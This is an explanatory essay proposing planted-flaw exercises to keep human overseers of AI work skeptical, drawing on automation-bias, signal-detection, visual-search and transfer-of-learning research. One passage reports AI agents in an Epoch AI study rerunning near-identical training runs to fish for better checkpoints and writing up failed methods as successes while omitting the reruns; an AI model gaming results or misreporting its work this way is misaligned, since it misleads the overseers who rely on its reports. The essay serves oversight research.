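# Planted-flaw exercises for keeping AI-trained overseers skeptical

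## What planted-flaw exercises are and why they are proposed

A planted-flaw exercise is a way to train overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system's work is sound. The organiser takes AI-written material that experts have found sound, plants errors in some of it, and mixes the altered items with the untouched ones. The trainee judges every item without knowing which is which, and afterwards learns where the errors were. In the fullest version, the organiser also corrupts some of the explanations given by an AI tutor, which is an AI system that teaches a person a subject or the job of checking. This gives the trainee practice in doubting the tutor as well as the work.

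### Learning from the system one has to check

The proposal responds to a worry that overseers will learn their field from AI systems like the ones they later check. Someone who learns experimental science from an AI system picks up both facts and a sense of what counts as enough evidence, such as how many repetitions to run, which comparison to make, and how large an effect to require. If the system is wrong about one of these, the trainee may adopt the mistake and then fail to notice it when checking that system or a similar one. Experts who learned their field elsewhere are better placed to catch such mistakes. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers who had spent months on the same questions read the papers that AI agents produced and rejected them.

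There is some evidence that even accurate help can leave people less able to judge alone. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did worse than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Trattner's explanation is that a person who trusts an assistant can copy its verdict instead of checking it against the rule that decides the case, and so gets no practice applying the rule. An assistant that is always right might therefore teach less than one known to err, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. So far he has explored the idea only in simulations, not with people.

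Automation bias is the broader term for relying on a machine instead of checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from commission errors, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. Their military example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of rote drill, and the system had a good reputation from the Gulf War. In some of the incidents a human operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target. The report quotes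 one assessment that describes operators as biased toward "trusting the system without question".

Distrusting the machine does not guarantee correct decisions either. The US Navy ran its comparable AEGIS system with a strong preference for human judgement, and in 1988 AEGIS correctly identified an ascending civilian airliner near the USS Vincennes. The crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

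People show the same tendency with current language models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy where the model was right but did not significantly help where it was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its outputs adopted the wrong answer more often than not. Most people seem to know that AI makes mistakes, so ignorance of this is probably not the main cause. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which 70% of respondents thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those asked said they check its output at least some of the time.

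The problems overseers have to catch can be quite subtle. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable's technique brought no improvement, and that Sol's reached 15% of the gain of a recent human method once they had allowed for its slower training. Both write-ups nevertheless suggested success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and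 Bye note that the texts contained little that was directly untrue, so a reader had to notice what was missing.

These are natural flaws, meaning errors that nobody put there as a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, predicts that such flaws will become harder to see, because training on human approval removes the errors that human judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. It also predicts that agents will make some mistakes no human researcher would, such as naming a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

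### The exercise step by step

Suppose a trainee is learning to review machine-learning experiments and has to read ten AI-written summaries of them, each with the underlying data attached.

The organiser first needs ten summaries that are known to be sound. Checking them takes longer than one might expect, because if a "sound" summary contains a flaw the organiser missed, a trainee who spots it will be marked wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides annotated flawed solutions for research on oversight, which is the kind of material required. The exercise is also limited to subjects with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and an organiser cannot write a reliable answer key for those tasks.

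Next, the organiser alters two of the ten. In one, the method produced a gain on a single arithmetic test in two small models, and the organiser changes the conclusion to a claim that the method improves reasoning in language models generally. In the other, the experiment compared the new method with a well-tuned older one, but the organiser gives an untuned model's score as the baseline, so that a gain of two points looks like twelve. The two alterations belong to different flaw families, which are groups of errors that share a mechanism. The organiser records where each alteration is and how to correct it.

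The organiser then has the AI tutor confidently defend the overstated conclusion, claiming that two models agreed and that agreement across models justifies a general claim. The tutor doesn't comment on the wrong baseline, and it explains the eight sound summaries correctly. A trainee who passes the overstated conclusion because the tutor vouched for it makes a commission error, and one who passes the wrong baseline because the tutor didn't object makes an omission error.

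The altered items go in at a set rate, here 20%, in random order. The trainee knows that some items may be false but not how many. For each summary, they decide whether it is sound and write down why, pointing to the data that settles it. "Something feels off" and "the baseline does not match the table" both count as flags, but only the second shows that the trainee checked the data. Asking for reasons could also produce most of the exercise's benefit. On the strict form of Trattner's theory, any genuine check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, so if a task already forces people to check, a tutor who seems fallible adds nothing. A trial of planted flaws would therefore need a comparison group that has to give reasons but sees no planted flaws.

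In the final debriefing, the organiser tells the trainee which items were false and gives the correct versions. The organiser also corrects the tutor's false explanation, so that the trainee doesn't leave with a bad rule about general claims. According to an article on the trade site eLearning Industry about a similar exercise for industrial workers, the learner should always see the right answer last, and designers should keep deliberate errors out of life-safety material such as respirator ratings. The article also cautions that convincing errors take a domain expert to write and become outdated as the software changes. Every answer the learner reviews in that exercise contains an error, so a learner could do very well at finding errors by objecting to everything. This is why the eight sound summaries in the exercise described here are as important as the two altered ones.

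### Catch trials and seeded bugs

One model for the exercise comes from radiology. Cancers appear in well under 1% of breast screening mammograms, and people miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Catch trials, which are cases with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones, are meant to counter this prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested one such protocol on volunteers in a laboratory. One person viewed each image, instead of the two in current practice, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Observers knew about the extra images and received feedback only on those, because only those had a guaranteed answer. They became readier to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from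 harmless shapes.

The other comes from software testing. A seeded bug is a fault deliberately put into a program to test or train the people who look for faults. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives the standard calculation: if testers have found 80 of 100 seeded faults, their testing is 80% effective on those faults, and they can extend the figure to real faults if the seeded ones are representative. The same condition applies to summaries of experiments, where a wrong baseline is easier to plant than a quiet omission like those in the Epoch AI write-ups. The programmer Gerald Weinberg, who described the practice in 1970, meant it for training and motivation as well as measurement. He took the idea from radar crews whose screens showed artificial aircraft to keep them alert.

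### Planting to train and planting to score

Organisations mostly plant errors to find out how well their checkers perform. *Human review*, guidance from the UK data regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to make sure a human reviewer's input is meaningful. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises companies to occasionally inject errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers notice, and share the results anonymously with the team. Planted errors are also used to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to compare AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did much the same with physics and machine-learning papers, keeping a clean copy of each to count false objections.

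Planted-flaw exercises need a different design for training than for testing. A test score is most informative when reviewers do not know they are being tested and the planted errors are about as rare and as hard to find as real ones. Learners need errors that appear often enough to practise on, prompt correction, and freedom to fail without consequences for their jobs. A good score is also weak evidence that the exercise taught anyone anything, because a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors may have caught 80% before the programme began. To show that the exercise trains people, an organiser has to compare trained and untrained people on later items, preferably ones with natural flaws and without a tutor's help.

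### Measuring the result

A trainee's hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items they flag, and their false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items they flag. If the trainee flags the wrong baseline, misses the overstated conclusion that the tutor defended, and flags one of the eight sound summaries, then H is 1/2 and F is 1/8.

Neither number means much alone, because a person can raise H simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two things that a training course might change. Sensitivity is how well a person tells flawed items from sound ones:

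d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion is how much evidence they need before they object:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means that the person flags sound and flawed items equally often. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that they are quick to object. The formulas assume that the apparent evidence for a flaw follows one bell curve for sound items and another of equal width for flawed items.

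For the trainee above, d' is 1.15 and c is 0.58. With only two flawed items, these figures are very rough, and a trainee who caught both would have an H of 1, for which z is infinite. (Chen and Howe handled the matching problem of zero false alarms by adding half an error.) Ten such sets would contain 20 altered summaries and 80 sound ones. A trainee with the same rates would flag 10 of the altered summaries and 10 of the sound ones. A second trainee who flagged 16 of the altered and 30 of the sound would have a d' of 1.16, practically the same, but a c of −0.26. The second trainee would catch six more flaws by flagging more readily, with practically no improvement in telling altered summaries from sound ones.

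*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows this in real data. People received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and richer presentations of the advice raised the share of trials on which they rightly followed or rightly overrode it from 61.8% to 66.9%. The presentations led people to follow the advice more often but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Following it more often raised their score because the advice was mostly right, and someone who always followed it would have scored 75%. Across all conditions, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which gives a d' (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of only about 0.3.

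### Earlier proposals and the nearest trial

In AI safety, Davidson (2023) proposed an early, similar exercise in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*. One AI would try to convince people of statements the organisers know to be true or false, a second would identify the misleading techniques it used, and further AIs would learn to recognise those techniques and help people spot them. Davidson lists several drawbacks, including that a technique may be specific to its context and never come up in testing, and that some manipulation works by leaving things out. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked whether the method could work for philosophical questions, where nobody has a list of statements that are surely true or false.

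Limited searches of the web and of preprint and medical databases, up to December 2026, found no trial of the whole exercise, which combines corrupted outputs, a tutor that sometimes misleads, and a later test on natural flaws. The closest was *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a randomised trial with 165 physics students. The researchers told students that their AI "Peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly, and those who had targeted dialogues with it scored on average 10.5 percentage points higher on the post-test. The full exercise would plant errors, but the researchers only warned students about them, and the test measured the students' knowledge of physics, not their skill at catching the Peer's mistakes.

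## What a trainee might learn: suspicion, scrutiny or a list of patterns

Suppose trainees catch 50% of the flaws in a test before a planted-flaw exercise and 70% afterwards. At least four changes could explain the increase. The trainees may object more readily to everything. They may have become better at telling flawed work from sound work. They may have learned to recognise only the kinds of flaw they practised on. Or they may be checking hard because they expect tests, and will stop when the tests end. An organisation that wants independent overseers needs the second change, across all kinds of flaw, but it cannot tell from the hit rate alone which change occurred.

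### How each change could come about

How readily people object depends partly on how often they have recently found something wrong. If one practice item in five is false, it is reasonable to treat a doubtful item as false, but a trainee may keep doing so in a job where only one item in fifty is false. A debriefing that spends much more time on missed flaws than on false objections would also encourage trainees to object more readily.

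In *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) produced this kind of suspicion in students who searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. One group practised only on bags that contained a weapon, and the other on a set where a fifth of the bags contained one. Both groups then looked for new weapons in a set where a fifth of the bags contained one. The first group found 72% of the new weapons and the second found 48%, but the first group also raised false alarms on 42% of the harmless bags, compared with 17% for the second. The first group was no better at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones, as measured by sensitivity (d').

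To get better at telling flawed items from sound ones, a trainee needs more than a warier attitude. They have to work out what evidence would look different if the item were flawed, and then get it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. They were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have settled the question, or misread evidence of the defect when they had it. An exercise could help if the debriefing demonstrates the check that would have exposed each flaw.

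An exercise could also help by teaching people what sound work looks like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, people whose training covered harmless objects at least as much as targets ended with a higher d', a measure of how well they could tell when a target was present, than people who had trained on targets. Target training left people inclined to say a target was present.

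A trainee can also improve by remembering where the errors were. Someone who has found three wrong baselines may sensibly start checking the baseline first. That routine will catch the next wrong baseline but not an invented citation, and it may do harm if it takes time away from other checks. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They taught 20 people where a language model tends to succeed and fail, and asked them before and after whether they would use it for each of a set of exam questions. Eighteen improved, but the gains came almost entirely in subjects that the teaching had named. In four subjects people got worse, apparently because they applied a description that did not fit. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The study had no untaught group and used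 the same questions both times, so some of the overall gain may come from practice.

If trainees check carefully only while they expect tests, the habit depends more on motive than on skill. Checking takes time on every item and helps only on the few that are flawed. A test adds a reason to check, because somebody will notice a miss, but that reason disappears once trainees believe the tests are over. The available evidence is only loosely related. Chen and Howe report that after searchers see a burst of target-rich images, the effect on their later searching wears off within a few dozen trials. Those searchers were responding to how often targets appeared, and a response to being watched may fade at a different rate. Fading also matters less to a company that plans to test its reviewers every week than to one that trains them once.

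### Four invented trainees

Suppose that, before training, four trainees each flag 50% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones. Half of the flawed items in the test belong to flaw families that the exercise includes, and half belong to other families. Each trainee has only one false-alarm rate, because sound items don't belong to any flaw family.

| | Hits, practised families | Hits, other families | False alarms | d', practised | d', other |
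| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Trainee A, more suspicious | 70% | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Trainee B, better at discriminating | 70% | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Trainee C, knows the practised patterns | 90% | 50% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Trainee D, while expecting tests | 70% | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Trainee D, after the tests end | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.28 |

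Trainee A catches more flaws only by objecting more often. A's criterion c drops from 0.64 to 0.12, while d' hardly changes. Trainee B finds more flaws of every kind and objects to no more sound work than before. B's c also falls, to 0.38, even though B has not become more suspicious. This is because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the bell curves for sound and flawed items, which shifts when the curves move apart. A fall in c is therefore a sign of greater suspicion only if the false-alarm rate has also risen.

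Trainee C averages 70% hits on the equal mix, with 10% false alarms, the same overall scores as B. The organiser's choice of test items decides which of the two looks better. C beats B by 20 points on a test of only practised families, but does no better than someone who never took the course when every natural flaw on the job falls outside those families.

When flaws are rare, A's suspicion produces many false alarms for each extra flaw caught. Among 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of them flawed, A would catch 10 of the flaws before training and wrongly flag about 98 of the 980 sound outputs. After training, A would catch 14 and wrongly flag about 216. That is 118 more false alarms for four more catches, or about 29 per catch. If a colleague needs half an hour to settle each false alarm, the extra ones take 59 hours. About 94% of A's objections would be wrong, up from 91%, and colleagues might stop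 taking them seriously. Most of this problem would not be visible in the exercise itself, because when a fifth of the items are flawed, the same shift in A produces only 2.4 extra false alarms per extra catch.

The organisation still gains from having more people like A if a missed flaw does more damage than 29 needless investigations. But it could probably get the same change with less effort by telling reviewers to flag more.

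### The transfer ratio

Transfer means improvement on flaws of a kind that did not occur in training. A simple way to express it is

transfer ratio = gain on unpractised families / gain on practised families

Trainee B gains 20 points on both the practised and the unpractised families, so the ratio is 1. Trainee C gains 40 points on the practised families and nothing on the unpractised ones, so the ratio is 0.

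Researchers who study perceptual learning call the same measure the "transfer index". In one experiment in *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, observers spent five daily sessions learning to judge the tilt of a small striped pattern. The smallest difference in tilt they could detect shrank by 42% at the orientation they had practised and by 12% at right angles to it. The average index was 0.25, so most of the improvement did not transfer to the unpractised orientation.

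The ratio can mislead if the organiser calculates it from hit rates. Trainee A then also scores 1, because suspicion raises hits on every family alike. Calculating it from d' avoids this, but A's gain on practised families is then close to zero, which makes the ratio meaningless. The ratio is therefore worth reporting only if trainees have clearly improved on what they practised. It can also fall below zero if people misapply a learned pattern, as Stringham's participants seem to have done.

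A single number may also be too few to describe transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), a review of a century of research on transfer, identifies nine dimensions along which a new situation can differ from the training, and argues that a single figure for distant transfer is misguided. *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* defines separate ratios for a new orientation and a new type of curve. An organiser training overseers might likewise report separate ratios for a new flaw family, a new subject, and work without the AI tutor.

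### Why learning might carry over, and why it might not

Research on varied practice is one reason for optimism. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews research from many fields and concludes that learners who meet more varied examples have a harder time at first but generalise better later. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary of the review, *The role of variability* (2022), counts over 150 studies and gives three competing explanations. Varied examples may show the learner which features matter, represent the real world more fully, or force the learner to rebuild the knowledge from memory each time. The summary adds that researchers have never directly compared the four kinds of variability they study, which include the number of examples and the order of practice. So an organiser can't tell from this literature whether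 to add flaw families, add examples within each family, or shuffle the order.

In *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*, Gonzalez and Madhavan describe an experiment that comes close to separating trainees B and C. Some students searched 400 X-ray images of luggage for objects from a single category, such as knives, while others searched for objects from five categories. The single-category students did better during practice, with 85% hits against 72%. The next day, both groups and a third with no training looked for dangerous objects that belonged to none of the practised categories. Students who had practised on five categories found 69% of the new objects, those who had practised on one found 35%, and the untrained group found 30%. Their false-alarm rates were 11%, 28% and 20% respectively. These average rates correspond to a d' of about 1.7 after varied practice,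 0.2 after narrow practice and 0.3 after none.

Each group had only 12 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Spotting a strange shape in a bag may also have little in common with noticing that a conclusion goes beyond its data. Still, anyone choosing between the two courses by practice scores would have chosen the wrong one. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes a related result, in which novices who trained on more images became better at finding fractures in X-rays they had not seen. Those fractures may have been easy to see, since the novices did better than chance before any training.

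Trainees' expectations may matter too. Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024), in *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, found that learners generalised more broadly when they expected later cases to vary more. Telling trainees that natural flaws will look different from planted ones is easy and might help them generalise, but it could also lead to more false alarms.

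A trainee who understands why something is a flaw might also recognise it in an unfamiliar form. The psychologist Charles Judd argued for this kind of learning, against the view that practice carries over only between tasks that share identical elements. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* recounts his experiment, in which learners who had a theoretical description of refraction did considerably better.

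Stating the principle may not be enough, though. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that a verbal statement of the principle did little for people who had read one example of it but greatly helped people who had read two. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, gave 124 management consultants two cases in which negotiators had settled a disagreement with a contract whose terms depended on a future event. Half the consultants compared the cases, and half studied them one at a time. In a later role-play, 59% of the pairs who had compared the cases used such a contract, against 33% of the other pairs. Only 17% of the consultants who studied the cases separately made any link between them, even though the cases were on consecutive pages.

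A debriefing that corrects items one at a time resembles the condition that worked less well. It might be better to show the trainee a wrong baseline from a machine-learning experiment next to one from a drug trial and ask what the two have in common.

The main reason for doubt is that people often rely on their memory of particular examples. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) had doctors diagnose skin disorders. Having seen a similar-looking case of the same disease helped the doctors more than having seen a dissimilar one, and this advantage was still present after two weeks. Requiring them to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing did not change the effect. This is discouraging for an exercise that uses written reasons to get trainees to think in general terms.

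A trainee may remember something even narrower than a flaw family. The University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) reports experiments by the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues in which people got better at finding guns, knives and scissors while the same images kept recurring. Their performance dropped sharply when new objects from the same categories appeared. British aviation security had already seen the same drop among working screeners after replacing a set of test images. A trainee might likewise learn to recognise one particular wrong baseline and miss the next one.

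More general research on mental training is also discouraging. *Cognitive Training* summarises meta-analyses of memory training, video games and music lessons, and reports that their effect on abilities unlike the ones trained is close to zero when the comparison group also did something active. Two families of flaws in the same job are much more alike than music and reasoning, so these results count mainly against large claims, such as the claim that planted flaws make people better critical thinkers.

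These theories suggest that the outcome will depend a good deal on how the organiser designs the exercise. Trainees would tend to end up like trainee C if the exercise uses only a few families of flaws, recycles items and gives corrections one at a time. They are more likely to end up like trainee B if it uses many families of flaws, fresh items and comparisons across subjects.

### A trial that could tell the outcomes apart

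The organiser would test everyone, then randomly assign them to planted-flaw practice or comparison practice. Both groups would read the same number of AI-written summaries, give reasons for the same number of verdicts and receive the same amount of feedback, but the comparison group's material would have no planted flaws. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* identifies the choice of comparison group as the key reason why studies of memory training disagree. If the comparison group did no practice, any gain in the planted-flaw group could come from the extra reading.

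People given matched practice, who read many summaries and rarely find anything wrong, may become slower to object, which would make the planted-flaw group look better even if it had not improved. The first test shows which group has changed. A third group, told only that AI systems make mistakes, would show how much of the effect is suspicion that a one-minute warning could produce.

An organiser with six flaw families could have each trainee practise on three, rotating the choice so that every family is practised by some trainees and new to others. Without rotation, the new families might simply be easier, and the organiser could mistake success on them for transfer. The flaws in the practised and new families also have to be of similar size. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points,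 41% at three points and 55% at four.

The final test would consist mostly of sound items, with no AI tutor. The flawed items would be new examples from the practised families, examples from the unpractised families, and natural flaws that experts had found in real AI output. The natural flaws are included because trainees might learn to notice signs of editing, such as a sentence that doesn't match the style around it. Trainees would again give a reason for each objection, and the organiser would sort the false alarms by reason. If someone like trainee C also starts objecting to sound baselines, part of the apparent skill is suspicion aimed at one kind of flaw. Suspicion can be that specific, as in an experiment Chen and Howe cite, where frequent appearances of one tool helped people find a rarer one, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

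A second test, perhaps two months later, would look for trainee D. The organiser could give everyone material that contains only natural flaws, telling half the trainees that their work may be scored and the other half only that the material contains no planted flaws. Both statements would be true, provided everyone had agreed at the start to later scoring. If the trainees who expect scoring do well and the others do badly, the trainees have kept the skill but lost the habit of using it. If both groups do badly, they have probably forgotten what they learned.

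The trial does not have to be enormous. To tell a hit rate of 50% from one of 70%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the standard formula is

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

where n is the number of independent judgements of flawed items in each group, and 0.6 is the average of the two rates. Telling 10% false alarms from 22% takes about 146 judgements of sound items per group, which is easy because most items are sound. Showing that the gain on practised families is 20 points larger than the gain on unpractised ones takes roughly twice as many judgements of each kind as the basic comparison, since it compares two differences.

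Judgements by the same person are not independent, because a careful reader tends to be careful throughout. If each person judges m flawed items and their judgements correlate at ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten items each and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 93 judgements to about 177, or 18 people per group. Similarly, thirty people who judge the same ten natural flaws provide 300 judgements, but if two of those flaws happen to resemble something planted in the exercise, the result may reflect that resemblance.

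## Experiments that insert targets into medical scans and baggage images

The largest body of experiments on planted errors comes from visual search, the study of how people look for a target among other things. Researchers insert known tumours into sets of scans, or weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and count how many targets people find and how often they report one that is not there. The results bear on whether people get better at detecting targets when they are frequent, and whether practice with some targets helps people find others.

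### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and signs of breast cancer.

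Chen and Howe describe a model in which a searcher inspects one object after another, judges whether each is the target, and at some point gives up. When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they call something a target, and to give up sooner. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, eye-tracking shows that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, which fits with giving up sooner. When flaws are rare, a reviewer of AI work might similarly accept a doubtful baseline or close the data file too early.

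Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search where targets were rare (1–30% of images) with a search where about half of the images contained a target. On average, rarity moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target". The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The criterion figure may be somewhat inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Even so, if rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a target, adding targets should mainly reduce that reluctance.

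Experienced doctors show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work. They gave the cases fictitious names and spread them over nine months, so that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

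In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases. In the later session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12% and wrongly flagged 27%. Of the 15 cancers they had missed in the clinic, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

These rates give a d' of 1.37 and a c of 0.16 in the clinic, and a d' of 1.79 and a c of −0.28 in the session. The radiologists became more willing to flag a case (lower c) and apparently also better at telling cancers from normal tissue (higher d'). The second change is much less certain, because with 50 cases of each kind the standard error of the clinic's d' is about 0.27, and a gap of 0.42 could easily be chance.

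The setting also changed along with the prevalence. In the clinic, flagging a healthy woman meant more tests for her, but in the session it had no consequences. The radiologists might have flagged more freely in the session even if cancers had been just as rare there. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the misses, but it does not address the different consequences of a false alarm. They also explain that a cleaner comparison is impractical because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

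Flagging more scans would not necessarily be an improvement. Screening 1,000 women, three of them with cancer, at the session's rates instead of the clinic's would find about 0.5 more cancers on average and send about 70 more healthy women for further tests, or roughly 130 extra false alarms per extra cancer found.

### Making targets more frequent

The inserted mammograms measured the radiologists' performance but were too rare to change it. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and other researchers tried to counteract the prevalence effect. As Chen and Howe describe the experiment, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this work. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback during the bursts. People missed targets no more often in the rare-target stretches than in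 the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d') stayed about the same. The method also required about 200 extra targets to help people find roughly 20.

The same researchers ran the test mentioned earlier, in which seeing one tool frequently helped people find a rarer tool, but seeing a water bottle frequently did not help them find a gun. If written work is similar, planting many invented citations might not make a trainee any readier to question a baseline. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies in the 2007 work, only the bursts increased detection of rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly.

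Later experiments with professionals were more encouraging. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new screeners on five blocks of simulated bags. After a block with frequent threats and feedback, the screeners found more of the rare threats and needed less evidence to report one. Chen and Howe note that sensitivity (d') also rose, both in this experiment and in a similar one with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. They propose that rarity had lowered sensitivity in those tasks and that the bursts of frequent targets restored it. Some of the screeners' improvement may also have come from practice, because Wolfe and colleagues compared a later block with earlier ones.

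Because the effect of a burst fades quickly, Chen and Howe mixed in extra targets throughout. In the most direct test of catch trials as a working method, they compared catch trials with the system used for breast screening in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. With catch trials, a single searcher saw about 71 extra images with a target for every 100 ordinary images. They expected d' to rise and planned to use the result to set up a large clinical trial.

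In the first experiment, volunteers looked for a faint letter T in visual noise and had to ignore a similar-looking L. Chen and Howe estimated the odds of each effect by repeatedly resampling their data. The odds were about 9 to 1 that catch trials raised the hit rate, 6 to 1 that they raised the false-alarm rate, and 3 to 1 that they raised d'. In the second experiment, faint disks stood in for tumours, with fuzzy edges if malignant and sharp edges if benign. The odds were again about 9 to 1 for a higher hit rate, but over 1,000 to 1 for more false alarms and 0.85 to 1, slightly worse than even, for a higher d'. False alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

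The researchers attribute the difference between the experiments to how easily people could tell a target from its background. In the first experiment, people with catch trials searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before declaring an image clear, against 13.5 seconds under double reading. In the second, they took about 15 seconds under either method, but they reported a target after only 9.7 seconds with catch trials, against 17.6 under double reading. The catch trials may therefore have made people search longer when the target was distinctive and decide faster when it was not. This is a guess, because only 13 people searched under the catch-trial method in each experiment. If it is right, it is bad news for oversight, because a subtle flaw in a write-up is more like the fuzzy disk, as when an overstated conclusion looks very much like a reasonable simplification.

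The volunteers were mostly undergraduates without training in mammography, which Chen and Howe acknowledge. They point out that radiologists reading real mammograms also have false-alarm rates of around 20%, and see no particular reason to expect experts to benefit more. A bigger limitation is that nobody searched alone without catch trials, so the study shows that catch trials were no better than a second reader, but not whether they were better than nothing. The two methods also combined people's verdicts differently. Double reading required two of three people to report the target, while the catch-trial method required the searcher and at least one of two reviewers to report it. The volunteers weren't tested later without catch trials, so the study can't show whether they learned anything lasting.

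Feedback also covered only the extra images, so it could correct misses but not false alarms. The organiser of a planted-flaw exercise knows which items are sound as well as which are flawed, so feedback can correct both kinds of error. This might not be enough to raise sensitivity, though. The 2007 bursts included feedback on images with and without targets, and d' still did not rise.

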